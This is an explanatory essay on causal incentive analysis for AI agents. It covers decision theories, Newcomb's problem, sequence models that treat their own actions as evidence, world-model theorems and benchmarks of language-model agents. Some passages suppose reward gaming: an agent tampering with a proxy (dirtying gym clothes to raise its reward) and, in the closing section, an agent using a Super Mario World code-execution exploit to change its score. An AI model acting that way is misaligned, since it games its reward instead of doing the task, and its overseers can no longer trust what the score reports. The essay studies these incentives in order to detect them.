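The graphical tests assume that the agent finds the best policy, that the diagram is correct, and that the agent treats its own decision as an intervention. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that all three assumptions may fail for real agents. The third matters most for proxies, because an agent that doesn't treat its decision as an intervention may try to change a variable that is only a sign of what it wants.

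### Treating an act as evidence

Suppose the calorie system can dirty or wash the gym clothes, and it earns 1 if the person has been active. With the earlier figures, finding dirty clothes raises the probability of activity from 0.5 to 0.9, and finding clean ones lowers it to 0.1. An agent that applies these figures even when it has dirtied or washed the clothes itself expects to earn 0.9 by dirtying them and 0.1 by washing them, a difference of 0.8. A causal reasoner expects 0.5 either way, because its own action, rather than the person's activity, determines whether the clothes are dirty.

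*Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to judge an act by what the act is evidence for, and *causal decision theory* by what the act brings about. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write both in terms of a hidden state s, which the agent can't see:

causal value of an act = sum over s of P(s) × utility of the act in s,

evidential value of an act = sum over s of P(s | act) × utility of the act in s.

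The theories can disagree only if the act is evidence about the hidden state.

An evidential decision theorist would say that the agent with the gym clothes has used the wrong evidence. The 0.9 probability applies to clothes that became dirty in the usual way, and this agent knows that it dirtied them on purpose. Unless its decision to dirty them is linked to the person's activity, the probability stays at 0.5 and the evidential agent has no reason to dirty the clothes.

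The disagreement is harder to avoid when the hidden state influences the choice. In one of the 2015 paper's examples, half of all people have a parasite that makes them like cats. Infected people pet a kitten 80% of the time, and healthy people 20%. Petting adds 1 to utility and infection subtracts 10.

| | Pet the kitten | Don't pet it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal value | −4 | −5 |
| Evidential value | −7 | −2 |

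The evidential agent leaves the kitten alone because petting it would be bad news, although petting can't cause an infection.

Some evidential decision theorists reply that the correlation vanishes once the agent knows its own motives, an argument known as the tickle defence. Suppose the parasite affects behaviour only by creating an urge to pet cats, which 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people have. An agent that notices the urge knows that it is infected with probability 0.8, and petting the kitten gives it no further evidence of infection. Petting is then worth −7 and not petting −8. Without the urge, petting is worth −1 and not petting −2. The evidential agent therefore pets the kitten in both cases, as the causal agent does. In graphical terms, knowing the urge closes the path between the parasite and the act.

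The defence requires the agent to notice every motive that is evidence about the hidden state. An AI system may not be able to do this, and someone who has read its source code may be able to predict its choice better than it can.

### Refusing a free look

Newcomb's problem involves this kind of prediction. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Evidential agents take only the opaque box, while causal agents take both.

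Everitt and colleagues let the agent look into the opaque box for free before it chooses. They also distinguish two kinds of evidential agent, one that treats only its next act as evidence and one that treats its whole plan as evidence. The table gives the highest value each agent expects from a plan it would carry out.

| Agent | Without looking | After looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
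| Causal | $501,000 | $501,000 | 0 |
| Evidential, next act | $990,000 | $501,000 | −$489,000 |
| Evidential, whole plan | $990,000 | $11,000 | −$979,000 |

An evidential agent that has seen the contents takes both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence about what is inside. It foresees this, so it refuses to look. It could also avoid the loss by looking and still taking one box, but it knows it would abandon that plan.

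The causal agent has no observation incentive for the contents, because it takes both boxes whatever they contain. It does have an intervention incentive, because ensuring that the box is full would be worth $500,000 if full and empty are equally likely. The agent would also pay to change its own later choice. In another version, it can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs and ends up with $700,000. The evidential agents don't sign, because they expect to take one box without a contract.

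A causal influence diagram can't represent the evidential agent's reasoning, because the arrows into a decision show only what the agent observes and leave out hidden influences on the decision. Everitt and colleagues say that agents that don't reason causally may need a different theory of incentives.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A learned system can reason like the naive agent with the gym clothes even if nobody chose a decision theory for it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens to sequence models, such as language models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence.

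In the simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box, so in the recordings, opening box 1 is perfect evidence that the prize is in box 1. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then treats its pick as if the expert had made it and predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

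The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. After an action a and an observation o, the two ways of updating the probability of a hidden state θ are

- as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),
- as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen a.

Ortega and colleagues tried both on a gambling task with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that this lever is better than any other given lever by 6. If the lever doesn't pay out, the odds are divided by 3, so even a losing pull doubles them overall. In two of the three runs they show, the model settled on a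 wrong lever. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more levers and moved towards the best one in all three runs.

This mistake also distorts the value of information. Suppose the model has picked an unopened box and may look inside before deciding whether to switch. Looking is worth half a prize, but the model assigns it no value because it is already certain what the box contains.

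To train a model to avoid the mistake, Ortega and colleagues let it act and then have the expert give its own choice of action at that point. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability. Recordings alone aren't enough, however many there are. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would happen next, and another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a case where the prize was elsewhere. The mistake does little harm when later observations reveal what the expert knew, and it doesn't arise if the model can see everything the expert knew.

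### What capable agents must have learned

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that language models learn P(Y | X) from passive text, not P(Y | do(X)). But text also reports experiments and their results, so it isn't purely observational. Two theorems instead assume that an agent performs well and establish what it must then know.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that is told how its environment has changed. A change may force a variable to a value, shift it by a fixed amount, or be a random mixture of such changes. If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, then in almost all models its choices determine the full causal diagram of the variables that affect its utility, and their probabilities.

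The proof relies on finding mixtures at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose a person is active with probability x after someone forces the gym clothes to be dirty. The calorie system observes nothing but is given the probability q that someone will force the clothes to be dirty; otherwise, someone will force the person to be inactive. High calories are best if q × x is above one half. If dirty clothes made people active with probability 0.9, the system would switch to high calories at q of about 0.56. If the clothes have no effect, x is 0.5 and low calories are best for every q below 1. The switching point therefore shows whether the system treats the clothes as a cause of activity or only as a sign of it.

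A nearly optimal agent must have learned an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links. The theorem applies only if the agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables in the environment. This excludes Markov decision processes, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could relax this condition. The best choice must also depend on the environment, and the agent must cope with changes to every variable. The theorem doesn't show that any existing system is this robust. If the training data don't determine which way a causal arrow points, no training method can produce such an agent from that data.

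Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study new goals instead of new environments. The agent acts in a process with finitely many states, all of which it can see and reach, and the transition probabilities stay fixed. It can pursue any sequence of up to n subgoals, and succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

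√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and observe which it pursues. For example, if repairs to a printer work 60% of the time, a good agent would aim for at least 25 successes in 50 attempts rather than fewer than 25, but it would aim for fewer than 35 rather than at least 35. For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is perfect and at most 0.14 if it succeeds half as often as it could.

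Agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action are an exception, because they can be optimal without their choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't see the whole state.

Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. An agent can choose among its own actions if it knows that a training session will leave someone both fitter and in dirty clothes, even if it does not know whether either causes the other. It needs to know the causal relationship only to predict what would happen if someone changed the clothes by other means, and questions about intervention incentives require this kind of prediction. Both theorems also concern information that an observer could extract from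 the agent's choices, and neither shows that the agent uses a model to plan.

### Tests of language-model agents

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can decide when to observe and when to intervene. Each agent must repair a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. It has 15 experiments, in which it can measure the system as it runs or set any of about 25 controls. A hidden causal model determines the results. To pass, the agent must recommend a repair that achieves at least 90% of the possible improvement and explain the causes correctly.

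| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired when one control affected only the reported outcome | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Repaired when the correlation pointed the wrong way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Repaired when there were two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Passed, all systems | 43% | 32% | 17% |

In the first row, the reported outcome is a proxy for the real one, and the agents usually avoided the control that changed only the proxy. They also did well when someone else chose the question. In a separate test of yes-or-no and probability questions about causal systems, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of the questions correctly in at least one set-up.

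Many failures came from the search for a repair. GPT-6 Astra tested a control that acted on the cause in 94% of its first attempts, but tried a working repair in only 50%, often because it missed the right dose or a second control. A simple program that ranked controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them repaired 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. Chen and colleagues say further experiments would be needed to distinguish failures of causal reasoning from failures of statistics or search.

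An earlier test shows more directly that an agent can predict well with a wrong causal diagram. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict a property of a crystal and to state the causal diagram behind it. With six variables and only observations, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly 92% of the time, but its diagrams scored 0.47 out of 1 for correct arrows. When it could also intervene, its diagram score rose to 0.80, while its prediction accuracy fell to 80%.

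### Incentives that the numbers don't produce

Even for a perfect causal reasoner, a graph can permit an incentive that doesn't exist, because effects along different paths can cancel. Everitt and colleagues reply by citing Meek's theorem, which implies that exact cancellations are rare, but near-cancellations are still possible. Suppose exercise adds 1 to fitness through a stronger heart and subtracts 0.99 through injuries. The incentive to change how much someone exercises is then worth only 0.01, but the graph would look the same if the incentive were worth 100.

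The theorem doesn't cover the tracker's firmware version, which isn't worth observing when half of all users are active. Considering more than one environment helps in such cases. If 80% were active, the best choice after a reading of "inactive" would be low calories with the good firmware and high calories with the bad one, so knowing the version would be worth 0.05. Richens and Everitt's proof uses the same idea, varying the environment until the best choice changes. Their result still has exceptions, such as a variable that affects only the spread of utility, not its average. An incentive that the graph permits is therefore best read as one that may be absent now but could appear if circumstances changed.

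### Imperfect agents and mistaken beliefs

Everitt and colleagues say the assumption of perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent. For agents that fall short of this limit, the tests can miss incentives as well as indicate ones that don't exist. For example, a badly trained calorie system might follow the distance estimate and ignore the step count, which earns 1.24. Making the estimate copy the step count exactly would raise this to 1.3, although the test rules out any gain from changing the estimate.

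An agent also acts on its beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose a sailor knows that pressure moves the needle and causes storms, but thinks that storms come on 30% of low-pressure days when the true figure is 75%. Sailing on such a day then seems worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the sailor always sails and sees no use for a barometer that is really worth 0.25. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that a model with the wrong observational probabilities may answer questions about interventions incorrectly even if its causal knowledge is correct.

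To predict what such an agent will do, an analyst needs a diagram of what the agent believes. Everitt and colleagues suggest networks of influence diagrams, which include the agents' beliefs. Richens and colleagues' method could help to find those beliefs, because it recovers the agent's model of the world if the agent acts almost optimally given what it believes.

### Missing arrows

A wrong diagram can also hide an incentive. Everitt and colleagues cite a demonstration that a particular sequence of moves makes the game *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code. An agent rewarded for points could in principle use such a sequence to change its score without finishing the game. A designer who didn't know this would draw arrows from the moves to the state of the game and from there to the score. The designer would also draw an arrow to the score from the program that calculates it, but no arrow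 from the moves to that program.

On this diagram, the test for instrumental control incentives rules one out for the scoring program, because the agent seems unable to affect it. The test for intervention incentives still flags the program, because changing it would change the score. This second test can therefore warn of influence that the designer has overlooked. It gives no warning if the missing arrow runs from the variable to the utility, or if the designer leaves the scoring program out of the diagram.

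Some situations don't fit a single diagram, because an early event determines which later arrows exist. For these, Everitt and colleagues recommend decision trees, which are more flexible but less compact. They also note that when it is unclear which diagram is right, the tests are simple enough to repeat for several candidates. A designer who suspects that moves might reach the scoring program can add that arrow and see the control incentive appear, but this doesn't help with an arrow that nobody has thought of.
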